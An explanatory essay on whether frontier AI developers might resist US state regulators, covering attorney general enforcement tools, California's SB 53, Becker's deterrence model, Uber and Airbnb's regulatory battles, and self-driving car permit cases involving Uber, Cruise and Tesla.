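# Will AI Developers Defy US State Regulators, and What Makes Enforcement Work?

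## What state regulators can do to an AI company

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, so states have written most of the binding AI law in the United States, including rules on chatbots, automated decisions about jobs, and the safety of the most capable general-purpose models. Some of the companies that train those models, known as frontier developers, could afford to fight a state for years. It is unclear whether a state can make these developers comply anyway, or whether they will operate first and get the law changed later, as Uber and Airbnb once did with local rules.

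On December 4, 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counted three serious proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which would displace stronger state laws. It also reported that the White House had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. None of the proposals is law, and the states have kept legislating despite an executive order from President Trump meant to restrain them. By June, state lawmakers, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the year before, the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the industry immediately, but also to preserve state law and let state officials enforce the federal rules, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General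 Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026).

### Who the regulators are

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate companies and sue them on the public's behalf. Every state and the District of Columbia let the attorney general enforce a consumer-protection law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, according to OpenCasebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* (2026), a law-school text. Attorneys general can use these laws against a company that misdescribes its chatbot, without any AI-specific statute. They have also been applying privacy, anti-discrimination and professional-licensing statutes to AI, PYMNTS reported in *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026).

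Other officials control things a company needs before it can start. Permit agencies decide whether a self-driving car may carry passengers or a gas turbine may run, and the activity is unlawful until they approve it. Utility commissions supervise electric companies, so they can influence the terms on which a data center gets power. Cities and counties control zoning and often grant tax breaks. Under Section 17206 of the California Business and Professions Code, district attorneys and the attorneys of the largest cities can bring the same unfair-competition cases as the attorney general.

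An AI model usually needs no such approval. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks (accounts of how they assess and limit severe risks) and report critical incidents, according to Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Developers don't have to wait for anyone's approval. So a state can withhold approval for a company's cars or turbines, but if it objects to how the company trains or tests a model, it mostly has to act afterwards, through an investigation and a lawsuit.

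### The tools

An investigation often begins with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. Most attorneys general can issue one before suing, and many can demand sworn statements and written answers, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's handbook, *State Attorneys General Powers and Responsibilities* (2021). In *Brovelli v. Superior Court*, 56 Cal.2d 524, the California Supreme Court found no constitutional objection to the head of a state department compelling evidence for an investigation without filing a charge.

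In California, however, the recipient of a subpoena can state an objection and refuse to comply under *Government Code section 11187*. Only a court can then decide whether the objection is valid, and the department head has to bring the case. Until a judge rules, the company risks little by refusing, and the state loses time.

An attorney general who has enough evidence can send the company a formal cease-and-desist notice or settle with it before filing a complaint. NAAG's *Consumer Protection 101* lists both options, along with the consent judgment, a settlement of consumer-law charges that a court enters as its judgment. If the state and the company can't agree, the state sues.

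The most publicized remedy is the civil penalty, money paid to the state for breaking a law. California's unfair competition law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", in the words of the California Attorney General's *Civil Fraud* page, and the maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation. That amount is trivial to a frontier developer, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. The maximum for a misleading statement about safety would be $2,500 if the court treated the statement as one violation, but $1 billion if it counted a separate violation for each of 400,000 customers who read it. SB 53 has a much higher maximum, which Cease and colleagues give as $1 million per violation, but a missing safety framework or an unreported incident looks more like one event than 400,000.

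An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A company that disobeys one risks punishment for contempt of court, so ignoring an injunction is much more serious than ignoring a regulator's letter. *Section 17203* of the California Business and Professions Code (2023) lets judges forbid unfair competition, appoint a receiver (an outsider who takes charge of a company's property) and order the company to return money to the people it came from.

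Such restitution needs victims whom the court can find and repay, but disgorgement, the return of profits, does not. Under the bill described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Assemblymember Maienschein Announce Bill to Compensate Victims*, companies would give up what they had earned through illegal conduct, and the money would go into a fund for people whom the wrongdoer could not repay. *Government Code section 12527.6* now lets a California court add disgorgement to the other remedies in the attorney general's unfair-competition and false-advertising suits, though the court must consider any penalties and restitution already ordered.

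Agencies that issue permits can refuse, suspend or revoke them, and the company usually has to stop the permitted activity while it contests the decision. Some statutes also contain a private right of action, which lets injured people sue the company themselves. They don't have to wait for an attorney general who may lack the staff or the will to bring a case. Where a statute awards a fixed sum to each person, a suit on behalf of millions can threaten a company more than anything the state would have sought.

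### How a company can respond

A developer that dislikes a rule can comply in full. It can also comply minimally, for example by publishing a safety framework so vague that nobody could show a breach. Or it can do business without asking permission where the law's application is disputed. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which option a company has chosen, and all three may turn out to be lawful.

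Resistance to an investigation is more visible. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in a pending suit against OpenAI, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Even if that is accurate, OpenAI may not have broken the law by holding back, because California's procedure allows objections until a court has ruled on them.

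A company can also file a pre-enforcement suit, which asks a court to block a law before the state enforces it. These suits typically argue that the law violates the Constitution or that federal law displaces it. A company can also withdraw a product from the state or move its operations elsewhere. It is easier to threaten a small state with leaving than California, where many of the leading developers have their offices and a large share of their staff.

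Defiance, in the strict sense, means knowingly continuing conduct that a law plainly forbids or that a regulator has ordered stopped. Several of these responses can become defiance. A company defies the state if it continues gray-area conduct after a court has declared that conduct illegal, or withholds documents after a judge has ordered it to hand them over. A company that obeys a law while suing to block it is not defying the state. Counting every lawsuit and redacted page as defiance would make developers look more lawless than they are. But a company can wear a regulator down for years without defying an order, so looking only for open defiance would miss much of the resistance.

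### When breaking a rule pays

The standard model of deterrence comes from a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker. Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted in 1974), assumed that a person commits an offense if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in elsewhere. He meant this to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offenses as well as robbery. In symbols, the expected utility of an offense is

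EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offense, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is the value that the offender puts on each outcome. For a company that cares only about average profit, U drops out and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. Such a company breaks a rule whenever the gain is larger than the probability of a penalty times its size. A gain of $10 million beats a one-in-five chance of a $40 million penalty, because the expected penalty is only $8 million.

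In this simple version, doubling the probability of punishment deters as much as doubling the penalty. Becker noted that offenders who like risk respond more to the probability, while those who dislike it respond more to the size of the penalty. He cited estimates for seven felonies, based on data from US states, in which the probability usually had the larger effect. Those estimates cover crimes such as burglary and may not apply to decisions by corporate boards.

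His argument about the cost of enforcement bears more directly on attorneys general. If offenders are neutral about risk, the cheapest policy for society is to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on those few, because investigators cost money and raising a fine costs almost nothing. A state cannot do this when a statute caps the penalty, but it can raise the odds of catching a violation. California's attorney general seems to have drawn that conclusion. In late 2025, his office announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", Cease and colleagues report.

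Besides the penalty, a developer has to weigh what it could gain from delay. Each month before a ruling is another month of sales, and in a fast-moving market the delay may also give it a lead over rivals that a later fine would not take away. The state may also repeal the rule, or Congress may override it, before the lawsuit ends. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, has a three-year preemption clause aimed at state laws on AI model development. The proposals that Hashim and colleagues reviewed in December would leave stronger state laws in place. A company planning to wait out a state law would rate its chances much higher under the Great American AI Act than under those proposals.

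A company has to weigh these against the revenue it would lose under an injunction, its legal bills, and the harm to its reputation with customers, investors and other regulators, which it can suffer even if it wins. Becker's framework can include such costs. He converted every kind of punishment into its equivalent in money, and noted that one could extend the calculation to arrests and trials that end without a conviction.

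An invented example shows how much the choice of remedy matters. A new state law requires chatbots to have an age check. One company's chatbot earns $50 million a month in that state with the check and $55 million without it. The law gave a year's notice, long enough to build the check without interrupting sales, but the company skips it. The lawsuit takes 24 months. If nothing stops the company sooner, it gains 24 × $5 million = $120 million, and it spends $10 million on lawyers whatever happens. The state has an even chance of winning. The table compares the company's final position with where it would be if it had complied from the start.

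| What the court orders if the state wins | State wins | State loses | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A $60 million penalty after 24 months | +$50 million | +$110 million | +$80 million |
| The same penalty, plus return of the extra profit | −$70 million | +$110 million | +$20 million |
| After 6 months, an injunction to add the age check | +$20 million | +$110 million | +$65 million |
| After 6 months, an injunction to go offline until the check works, which takes another 6 months | −$280 million | +$110 million | −$85 million |

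The penalty would not deter the company even if the state were certain to win. Taking back the extra profit helps, but the company still comes out ahead on average. The mild injunction ends the violation but does not deter it, because the company keeps the profit from the first six months. Only the order to go offline deters the company. It costs the company the whole $50 million a month that the product earns, compared with $5 million for the age check, so violating the law is no longer profitable on average once the state's chance of getting such an order passes about 28%.

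These numbers favor the injunction. A judge might well hesitate to shut down a popular product over an age check. Becker noted that judges and juries may likewise be unwilling to impose harsh sentences, so a more severe punishment can make any punishment less likely.

Companies also don't do this calculation each time they face a new law. Much compliance is habit. A legal department reads the law and writes a procedure, and people follow it. Becker allowed for something like this by including in his model a person's willingness to commit an illegal act, which education might reduce. He also denied that the model assumed perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. Including willingness makes the model hard to refute and less useful for forecasting, because if a developer obeys a rule it could have profitably broken, one can always say it must have been unusually law-abiding.

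Employees can also push a company to comply. The California Attorney General quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of a meaningful risk that fast progress will soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. People who believe that may quit if their employer defies a safety law, and skilled researchers are hard to replace. They may also report violations to the state. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, which makes detection more likely without requiring the attorney general to add investigators.

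Companies can only guess how often California will sue under SB 53, or what a court will count as a violation, because the law has less than a year of history. A confident founder and a cautious general counsel can read the same statute and disagree so much that one puts the risk several times higher than the other. The company's decision may depend on which of them the board believes.

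## Uber and Airbnb: operating first, changing the law later

A company that expects a rule to disappear can pay the fines while it waits. Some companies go further and enter a business that existing law restricts or forbids, planning from the start to get the law changed. The law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry call this regulatory entrepreneurship. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), they write that these companies differ from others because legal change is "a significant part of the business plan".

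Ordinary corporate lobbying is mostly defensive. American carmakers have long fought stricter fuel-efficiency rules, for example, but they didn't need to change the law to start making cars. Uber's founders faced laws that restricted their basic business. Most large cities let only licensed taxis carry paying passengers, and many kept the number of licenses very low. In the 2016 draft of their article, Pollman and Barry add that such a company doesn't need a formal repeal, because a credible promise from regulators not to enforce the law is just as good for business.

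### The playbook and where it works

The company starts serving customers without asking a regulator. It argues that the old rules don't apply because the officials who wrote them could not have anticipated its technology. Pollman and Barry think a motivated entrepreneur can often manufacture a legal gray area this way, and that such companies don't much care at first whether their reading of the law is correct.

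Then the company tries to grow "too big to ban". Pollman and Barry give the example of Uber, which cut its prices by a quarter in two California cities and paid drivers the difference. Each new passenger this attracted was also a voter who would complain if the city banned Uber.

When regulators act, the company asks its users to protest. Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles once ordered Uber to stop operating in the state. Uber sent its Virginia customers the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds of them emailed him within days. It also hired lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone, and a few weeks later the state granted a temporary permit.

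Pollman and Barry argue that these tactics are more likely to work when the product is easy to scale and the company is in frequent contact with its users and knows where they live, so that it can direct their complaints to the right politician. It also helps if some users have sympathetic stories to tell on television and others are rich, since research on American policy finds that laws are more likely to change when high earners want them to.

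The type of penalty also matters, because a company can budget for a civil fine but not for its executives going to prison. Some states make it a felony to run an unlicensed money-transfer business, and Pollman and Barry report that mobile-payment companies have been more cautious as a result.

They consider state and local laws easier targets than federal ones. Cities and states can change their laws faster, often before a startup runs out of money, and influence costs less there. Two months before New York City's 2013 mayoral election, the candidates had raised about $35 million, while spending on all federal elections in 2012 came to about $7 billion. A company can also choose where to fight first and can survive losing in some places. When Portland, Oregon, resisted, Uber opened across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in Portland's suburbs. Portland's mayor complained that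 the company had "surrounded us".

Judges are harder to influence than politicians, especially federal judges, who are appointed for life. Several well-known companies that tried the strategy and failed, including the file-sharing service Napster and the television streaming service Aereo, were fighting national copyright law in federal court. But a slow lawsuit can help a company by giving it more time to sign up users.

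### From city streets to state law

In San Francisco, its first city, Uber reportedly ignored a cease-and-desist demand from transit regulators. That would count as defiance even if Uber believed that taxi law didn't apply to it, because a regulator had ordered it to stop.

Uber went further in Paris, where it kept its UberPop service running after a new transport law made it illegal. According to Pollman and Barry, the company repeatedly paid its drivers' fines, and the head of Uber France told drivers to come to the company if the police fined them. While Uber was paying, issuing more fines would not give drivers a reason to stop. French prosecutors also charged Uber executives, and a company can't as easily reimburse its managers for a criminal trial.

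The best-known American fight took place in New York City in 2015. The city threatened to limit the annual growth of ride-hailing companies to 1%, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Uber Took Manhattan* (2017), an interview with Bradley Tusk, who advised Uber in the dispute. Uber added a "de Blasio" button, named after the mayor, to its app. The button always showed a 25-minute wait and directed users to a petition. Uber also offered free rides to people who would join a protest at City Hall. Opponents of the cap sent the city more than 20,000 emails in five days. In television advertisements, Uber drivers said the work had rescued them from unemployment or missed mortgage payments. The city dropped the plan. Tusk said New York mattered so much because a defeat there would have encouraged other cities to follow.

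But Uber had won only a delay. In August 2018 the City Council froze most new licenses for ride-hailing vehicles. By then New York had more than 100,000 for-hire vehicles, up from about 63,000 in 2015, the New York Times reported. The cap stopped further growth but let Uber and its rivals keep what they had gained in those three years.

Uber had been losing to cities elsewhere as well. *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2024) counts 130 local bans on ride-hailing in 64 cities between 2009 and 2019. Uber and its smaller rival Lyft responded by lobbying state legislatures, which can usually override local law. In 2016 Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states, and together with Lyft it had more than Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart combined.

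One practical obstacle was insurance, because insurers and the companies disagreed about who should cover a driver who was logged in to the app but had no passenger yet. They settled this in March 2015 with a compromise covering every stage of a ride, and many states copied it. By December 2015, 29 states and the District of Columbia had passed some form of ride-hailing law, according to the R Street Institute (2018), a free-market think tank. When Delaware followed, Uber's *Thank You, Delaware!* said more than 30 states had such laws and credited riders and drivers with speaking up.

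The National Employment Law Project's *Uber State Interference* (2018) argues that the companies wanted these state laws not only to make the service legal but also to settle that drivers were not employees, which would exempt the companies from minimum-wage, unemployment-insurance and workers' compensation rules. The organization campaigns for workers, so it is likely to suspect the companies' motives, but later events in California fit its account.

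### Proposition 22

In January 2020 a new California law, AB 5, made it much harder to classify workers as independent contractors, but Uber and Lyft continued to treat their drivers as contractors. In May the attorney general and three city attorneys sued both companies, and in August a judge ordered them to comply. The companies threatened to suspend service across the state, and an appeals court put the order on hold. The appeals court upheld the order on October 22.

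Twelve days later, before the order had taken effect, California voters approved Proposition 22 with nearly 59% of the vote. The ballot measure makes app-based drivers contractors if the companies meet certain conditions, and it requires the companies to give them a pay guarantee and some help with health insurance. Uber, Lyft and the delivery companies spent about $200 million on the campaign, roughly ten times as much as their opponents. The California Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2024.

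California did almost everything right. It had a recent statute and an attorney general willing to sue, and it won an injunction about three months after filing. The companies still kept their business model, because the state lets a company that can collect enough signatures put its own law on the ballot. Few other states would have given them so direct a way to escape the statute. Proposition 22 was also expensive to win, and the companies thought it wise to offer drivers something in return.

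### How much of this was the strategy?

Uber got what it wanted in most states, but it might have done so without breaking any rules. In *Entrepreneurship and Regulatory Voids*, a working paper later published in a journal, Deerfield and Elert (2022) studied how long each state took to legalize ride-hailing after companies had begun operating locally, often illegally. They used survival analysis, a method for studying the time until an event that can include cases where the event hasn't happened yet. States with greater "regulatory freedom", meaning a lighter general burden of regulation, legalized ride-hailing sooner.

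The same strategy worked faster in states that already regulated business lightly. The study can't show whether operating illegally sped up Uber's acceptance. Those states might have accepted Uber just as quickly if it had asked first, which it seldom did.

Wen and colleagues come closer to testing a particular tactic, asking users to petition the state government. They recorded whether ride-hailing companies had done this in each state and year from 2012 to 2019, then looked at whether the state legalized the service and how many of four safety requirements it imposed: extra insurance, fingerprint checks, commercial licenses and annual vehicle inspections. Where the companies had mobilized users, legalization was more than four times as likely, but the rules were also over 75% stricter by the researchers' count. Ordinary lobbying was also associated with legalization, but with looser rules.

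The companies chose where to campaign, so those states may already have differed from the rest. The researchers tried to correct for this by using protests by Airbnb hosts to predict where Uber would mobilize riders, but they don't claim to have shown cause and effect. User campaigns were associated with stricter rules only where users could write their own messages to lawmakers, which supports the researchers' suspicion that users sometimes asked for things the company didn't want. Uber may have noticed this, since its petitions peaked in 2015 and then became rare, while it kept hiring more lobbyists.

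*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) describes the process in two steps. First, cities and states kept their taxi rules on the books, but these were "successfully disregarded by a new entrant". Then politicians wrote separate rules for Uber, largely on terms it could accept, so taxis and Uber worked under different laws. Customers and drivers took part mainly when Uber or its opponents organized them, and Collier and colleagues think drivers gained less from this than customers did.

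That account doesn't explain why regulators let the first step happen. *Uber Über Regulation?*, a study of the taxi market, reports that regulators rarely pursued harsh enforcement even where the service was illegal. *Stalling the State* (Mazur and Serafin, 2022), which followed court cases against Uber drivers in Cracow, Poland, found that Uber also slowed enforcement through tactics such as disputing how the law should classify the service, dragging out proceedings, and taking a long time to comply. Some officials were happy to allow these delays because they gave voters cheap rides and spared politicians a fight with the taxi industry over formal deregulation. When a regulator appears too slow for a new technology, other officials may prefer the delay.

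### Places where Uber lost or waited

Uber's record looks less impressive outside the cities that made it famous. According to Mobility Lab, a transportation research group, Uber began operating illegally in Portland in 2014, but then hired a well-connected lobbyist and agreed to suspend service for several months while the city wrote new rules. In 2017 the New York Times revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify regulators and show them cars that didn't exist. Portland opened an investigation. Lobbying would probably have won Uber a state bill overriding the city's rules, but the bill failed because the company had hidden from inspectors.

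Ride-hailing companies had to wait until the summer of 2017 for permission to operate in New York State outside the city. A state senator had introduced a bill to allow them two years earlier, according to the New York State Senate. In Texas, Austin required fingerprint checks for drivers. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a local vote to repeal the requirement, lost in May 2016, and left the city. They returned a year later, after the Texas legislature overrode Austin's rules. Uber also began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, but California made it stop.

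Foreign governments' responses to Uber varied even more. *Regulating Uber* compares the United States, Germany and Sweden, and reports that responses in rich countries ranged from a warm welcome to outright bans. *The politics of Uber* (Valdez 2022), which compares cities including New York, attributes much of the variation to the rules governments already had. Valdez also found that Uber kept contesting rules after nominally accepting them, so governments with good laws still had to enforce them.

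### How New York made Airbnb comply

Airbnb, which connects travelers with people renting out their homes, used many of Uber's methods. In 2015 it spent $8.4 million to defeat a San Francisco ballot measure that would have tightened the limits on short-term rentals. More than 2,000 volunteers knocked on 285,000 doors, and the measure lost by ten points.

New York was less accommodating. State law had for years banned most rentals of entire apartments for less than 30 days, and in 2016 the state added fines of up to $7,500 for advertising them. Airbnb sued, then dropped the case when the city agreed to enforce the law against hosts and not the platform. In 2023 the site still offered about 22,000 short-term rentals in the city. Tusk had said in the 2017 interview with Kellogg Insight that Airbnb had "misplayed New York", and had wrongly claimed that the law effectively made it impossible for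 the company to operate there.

The fines had failed because the city had to catch hosts one at a time. An inspector had to work out the address behind a listing, get into the building and establish that someone was renting the apartment illegally. With thousands of hosts and few inspectors, each host could reasonably expect to get away with it. In terms of Becker's model of deterrence, the penalty was large but the probability of being caught was tiny.

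Local Law 18, which the city began enforcing in September 2023, requires hosts to register. A host generally has to live in the home, stay there during the visit and take no more than two guests. Most importantly, platforms such as Airbnb must verify a host's registration with the city before processing a booking, and they face penalties if they take money for an unregistered rental.

Airbnb called the law a de facto ban and sued, but a judge dismissed the case that August. Inside Airbnb, an independent project that collects data from the company's website, counted about 22,000 short-term listings in New York in early August and fewer than 7,000 on the day enforcement began, so most of the listings the city objected to disappeared within weeks. Many hosts had switched to stays of 30 days or more, which the law doesn't cover, so the total number of homes on the site fell by much less. The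 drop in short-term listings is therefore weak evidence of whether the law made apartments cheaper or easier to find.

The design worked for several reasons. A few companies with complete booking records had to do the checking, so the city no longer had to watch thousands of hosts. There was also little room to argue about whether a host had a valid registration. Airbnb couldn't keep the business going by paying other people's fines, because each unlawful booking would now be a violation by Airbnb itself. By 2023 it was also a public company operating worldwide, and openly breaking the law in New York would have risked a great deal for the sake of one city.

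### Is it lawbreaking or democracy?

Uber's critics think the company simply broke the law and got away with it. One critic, Benjamin Edelman, wrote that its business model was "predicated on breaking the law". Taxi companies had paid for licenses, insurance and fingerprint checks that Uber skipped, so obeying the rules put them at a disadvantage. The rules were also meant to keep people safe. Wen and colleagues cite 102 alleged assaults and 395 alleged incidents of sexual harassment involving Uber and Lyft drivers in the United States in 2014 and 2015.

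The law professor Michael Kang, in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), defends the companies on democratic grounds. Taxi and hotel rules had protected established businesses for decades, and hardly any voters had thought about them. By operating in a gray area, Uber forced politicians to decide whether the rules still made sense, after the public had seen the alternative and could say which it preferred. Kang thinks the public should have a say even when it sides with the regulator, as it did in some disputes over rental e-scooters.

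He also limits the argument to regulation by elected governments. A competitor or injured customer with a private right of action can ask a court to stop the company, and has no reason to care how popular it is.

The evidence on user campaigns gives Kang some support. Wen and colleagues found stricter safety rules where Uber mobilized the most people, whereas one would expect weaker rules if legislators had merely surrendered to the company. Some of the old rules may also have done little good. *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) compared trips by licensed and unlicensed drivers in New York City and New Jersey, and trips before and after deregulation in Houston. It found no consistent evidence that licensing improved driving or passengers' ratings. These findings don't cover wages, traffic or the losses of taxi owners.

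Kang's argument is weaker when the company pays for most of the debate. In the Proposition 22 campaign, voters heard far more from one side than the other. Uber's 25-minute button in New York was propaganda, and the riders who signed the petition were responding to a prediction the company had made up. A referendum like this still counts as democratic, since people were free to vote no, but it is a poor way to find out what they would have wanted with better information.

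Companies could also have asked for new rules before starting. Biber, Light and colleagues (2017), in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*, point out that a regulator facing a new kind of business can block it, exempt it, apply the old rules or write new ones. Writing new ones takes work even when everyone agrees on the goal. A hotel can have staff meet the fire inspector, but someone who rents out a spare room ten days a year may be at work when the inspector comes. Biber and colleagues recommend that, by default, the law favor neither the newcomer nor the established business. That is reasonable, but a company may wait years for such rules, which is why many founders prefer to start without permission.

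In The Regulatory Review's *On Startups and Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2023), Pollman said one could judge success by whether a company got the law it wanted, or by whether consumers and others were better off in the long run. Uber does much better on the first test than on the second, where people still disagree.

### Would it work for a frontier developer?

Pollman and Barry wrote about companies whose business depended on changing the law. Frontier developers mostly aren't in that position. SB 53 doesn't forbid anyone to train or sell a model. A developer that dislikes it has more in common with a carmaker fighting fuel standards than with Uber, whose service may have been illegal from the start. This would change if a state required permits for models.

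SB 53 is also clearer about whom it covers. Uber could say that the people who wrote the taxi rules had never imagined a smartphone app, but California's legislators wrote SB 53 with frontier developers in mind. Consumer-protection laws are older and broader, so a developer has more room to argue about how they apply to a chatbot.

Chatbots can add users quickly because a new user can sign up in a minute. But Pollman and Barry warn that rapid growth is difficult if it requires slow, expensive investment, and frontier models need data centers, which need land and power. A state that can't act quickly against the software may have more time to act on the data centers.

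Developers are well connected to their users, many of whom open a chatbot every day and tell it a great deal about themselves, but it is less clear what developers would ask them to protest against. Uber's riders could lose a service they relied on, and its drivers could lose their income. Chatbot users would barely notice whether the developer had published a safety framework. An age check would annoy more of them, and an order to take the product offline would annoy nearly all of them, so the remedies that deter companies most may also be the easiest to campaign against.

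Chatbots appeal to rich and poor alike, and a developer could surely find a small-business owner to speak up for it, as grateful drivers did for Uber. But it would have no opponent like the taxi companies, which were unpopular in many cities. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, Pollman and Barry consider unpopular rules among the easiest to overturn. Rules meant to protect children or prevent disasters are harder to portray as a favor to a rival industry.

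The penalties under SB 53 do fit the pattern. They are civil fines on the company, and a frontier developer could easily afford the maximum for a single violation. Executives do not face prison merely because their company failed to publish a document.

Uber beat many cities by persuading state legislatures to overrule them. SB 53 is a state law, so a developer that wants it overruled has to go to Congress, where Pollman and Barry expect change to be slower and much more expensive. AI companies have already been spending money on federal campaigns, so they may think they can afford it. They also can't surround California as Uber surrounded Portland, because a friendlier law in Nevada would not excuse them from SB 53.

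Much also depends on who enforces the law. An elected attorney general may hesitate to sue a company that millions of voters like. Once the case is in court, having many users helps a developer much less, although it could still benefit from the delay, as Uber did.

Pollman and Barry think startups have an advantage because their investors accept a high risk of failure in return for rapid growth. Frontier developers have raised money from such investors, and they are racing each other for customers as Uber raced Lyft. But they also have large businesses to protect, as Airbnb did when it began checking registrations in New York. It isn't obvious whether the pressure to grow or the need to protect the existing business would matter more to a board deciding whether to obey a state.

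## Self-driving cars in California: companies that need a permit

Uber's ride-hailing business grew for years while cities argued over whether taxi law covered it. In December 2016 the company tried the same approach with self-driving cars in San Francisco, and California stopped it within about a week. California requires a permit for self-driving cars, so this time Uber needed approval before it started.

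### The permits

The California legislature first allowed self-driving tests on public roads in 2012. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued rules for tests with a human driver in 2014 and for driverless cars in 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV grants separate permits for testing with a trained driver ready to take over, testing without a driver, and commercial use, which it calls deployment. Under the California DMV's regulations, a company may not deploy a self-driving car on public roads until the department approves its application.

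A company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates charter and limousine services, to carry passengers. Companies with a DMV testing permit can join a pilot program and give free rides, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. To charge fares, a company needs both a DMV deployment permit and the CPUC's authorization. To carry passengers without a driver, it must also submit a plan for keeping them safe.

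Companies can wait months for approval but lose permission much faster. On August 14, 2026, the CPUC (2026) approved a request that Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, had filed on January 28. If the DMV finds an unreasonable risk to the public, it can suspend a permit immediately, with no set end date. The company's authority to carry passengers then lapses automatically, as Commissioner Matthew Baker noted in *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling that would clarify how companies regain that authority.

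### Uber's week in San Francisco

Uber began its test on December 14, 2016, without a testing permit. The permit cost $150, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration*, a campaign group's account. The DMV ordered Uber to stop that same day, and Uber refused, as Reed reported in *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles* (2016). Uber argued that the rules covered only fully autonomous cars, and that its Volvos had something closer to ordinary driver assistance. It had used similar gray-area arguments against taxi regulators, but it defied the DMV when it continued after being told to stop.

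On December 21, before any court had decided whether Uber's cars counted as autonomous, the DMV moved to revoke the registrations of all 16 because Uber hadn't properly marked them as test vehicles, according to Thanawala's *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* (2016). An unregistered car can't legally use a public road, whatever software it runs, so Uber could have kept arguing about the definition, but it couldn't have legally kept testing on public roads in the meantime. Uber ended the test that day, after a meeting with the DMV and the attorney general's office, according to Auto Rental News' *Uber Ends Self-Driving Pilot in San Francisco* (2016).

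Less than 24 hours after announcing the withdrawal, Uber was trucking the cars to Arizona with the support of Governor Doug Ducey, according to KQED's *Uber Pulls Self-Driving Cars From S.F. Streets, Sends Them to Arizona*. A few months later it got the $150 California permit after all. In March 2018 one of its test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. Arizona was more lenient, but California would have permitted a similar test, so requiring a permit might not have prevented her death.

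### Cruise loses its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had asked for permission, and on August 10, 2023, the commission let it charge for driverless rides in San Francisco around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders, stalled at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The California State Assembly notes that the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit at the time. The DMV was reluctant to shut Cruise down, so it got the company to agree to halve its fleet.

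On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. It traveled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour, according to the California DMV's (2023) suspension order. Cruise met with officials the next day. By the DMV's account, the video officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise didn't disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency, asked for the full recording and received it on October 13. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that its staff had tried to play the whole video, that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging.

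On October 24 the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites the performance of the cars and misrepresentation of safety information. Police could impound any driverless test car that Cruise kept running, but Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The company had 60 days to request a hearing, though a request wouldn't pause the suspension. On October 26 Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide.

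Cruise later paid fines of $112,500 to the commission and $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator, and it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal investigators a false crash report. The total of about $2.1 million was trivial for a project on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion.

Cruise never regained its permission to operate without a human driver in California, and late in 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension wasn't the only cause. But by then Cruise had gone a year without driverless fares in San Francisco, its main market, while Waymo kept carrying passengers.

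### Tesla and the word "Autopilot"

Tesla's dispute with the DMV was about advertising. Its Autopilot feature helps a car accelerate, brake and stay in its lane on highways, while Full Self-Driving can also change lanes and obey traffic signals in cities (Roy and Kirkham, *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold*, 2025). From May 2021, Tesla used these names on its website and claimed there that the system could make trips with no action from the person in the driver's seat. The DMV considered this misleading because the cars couldn't operate autonomously.

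The DMV also took action against Tesla's ordinary licenses to make and sell cars. It dates its formal accusations to November 2023, though press reports say 2022. An administrative law judge took evidence in July 2025 and later proposed suspending both licenses for 30 days. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department accepted the judge's findings on December 16 but reduced the penalty. It put the suspension of the manufacturing license on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" or lose its license to sell cars for 30 days. Tesla had already added the word "Supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving.

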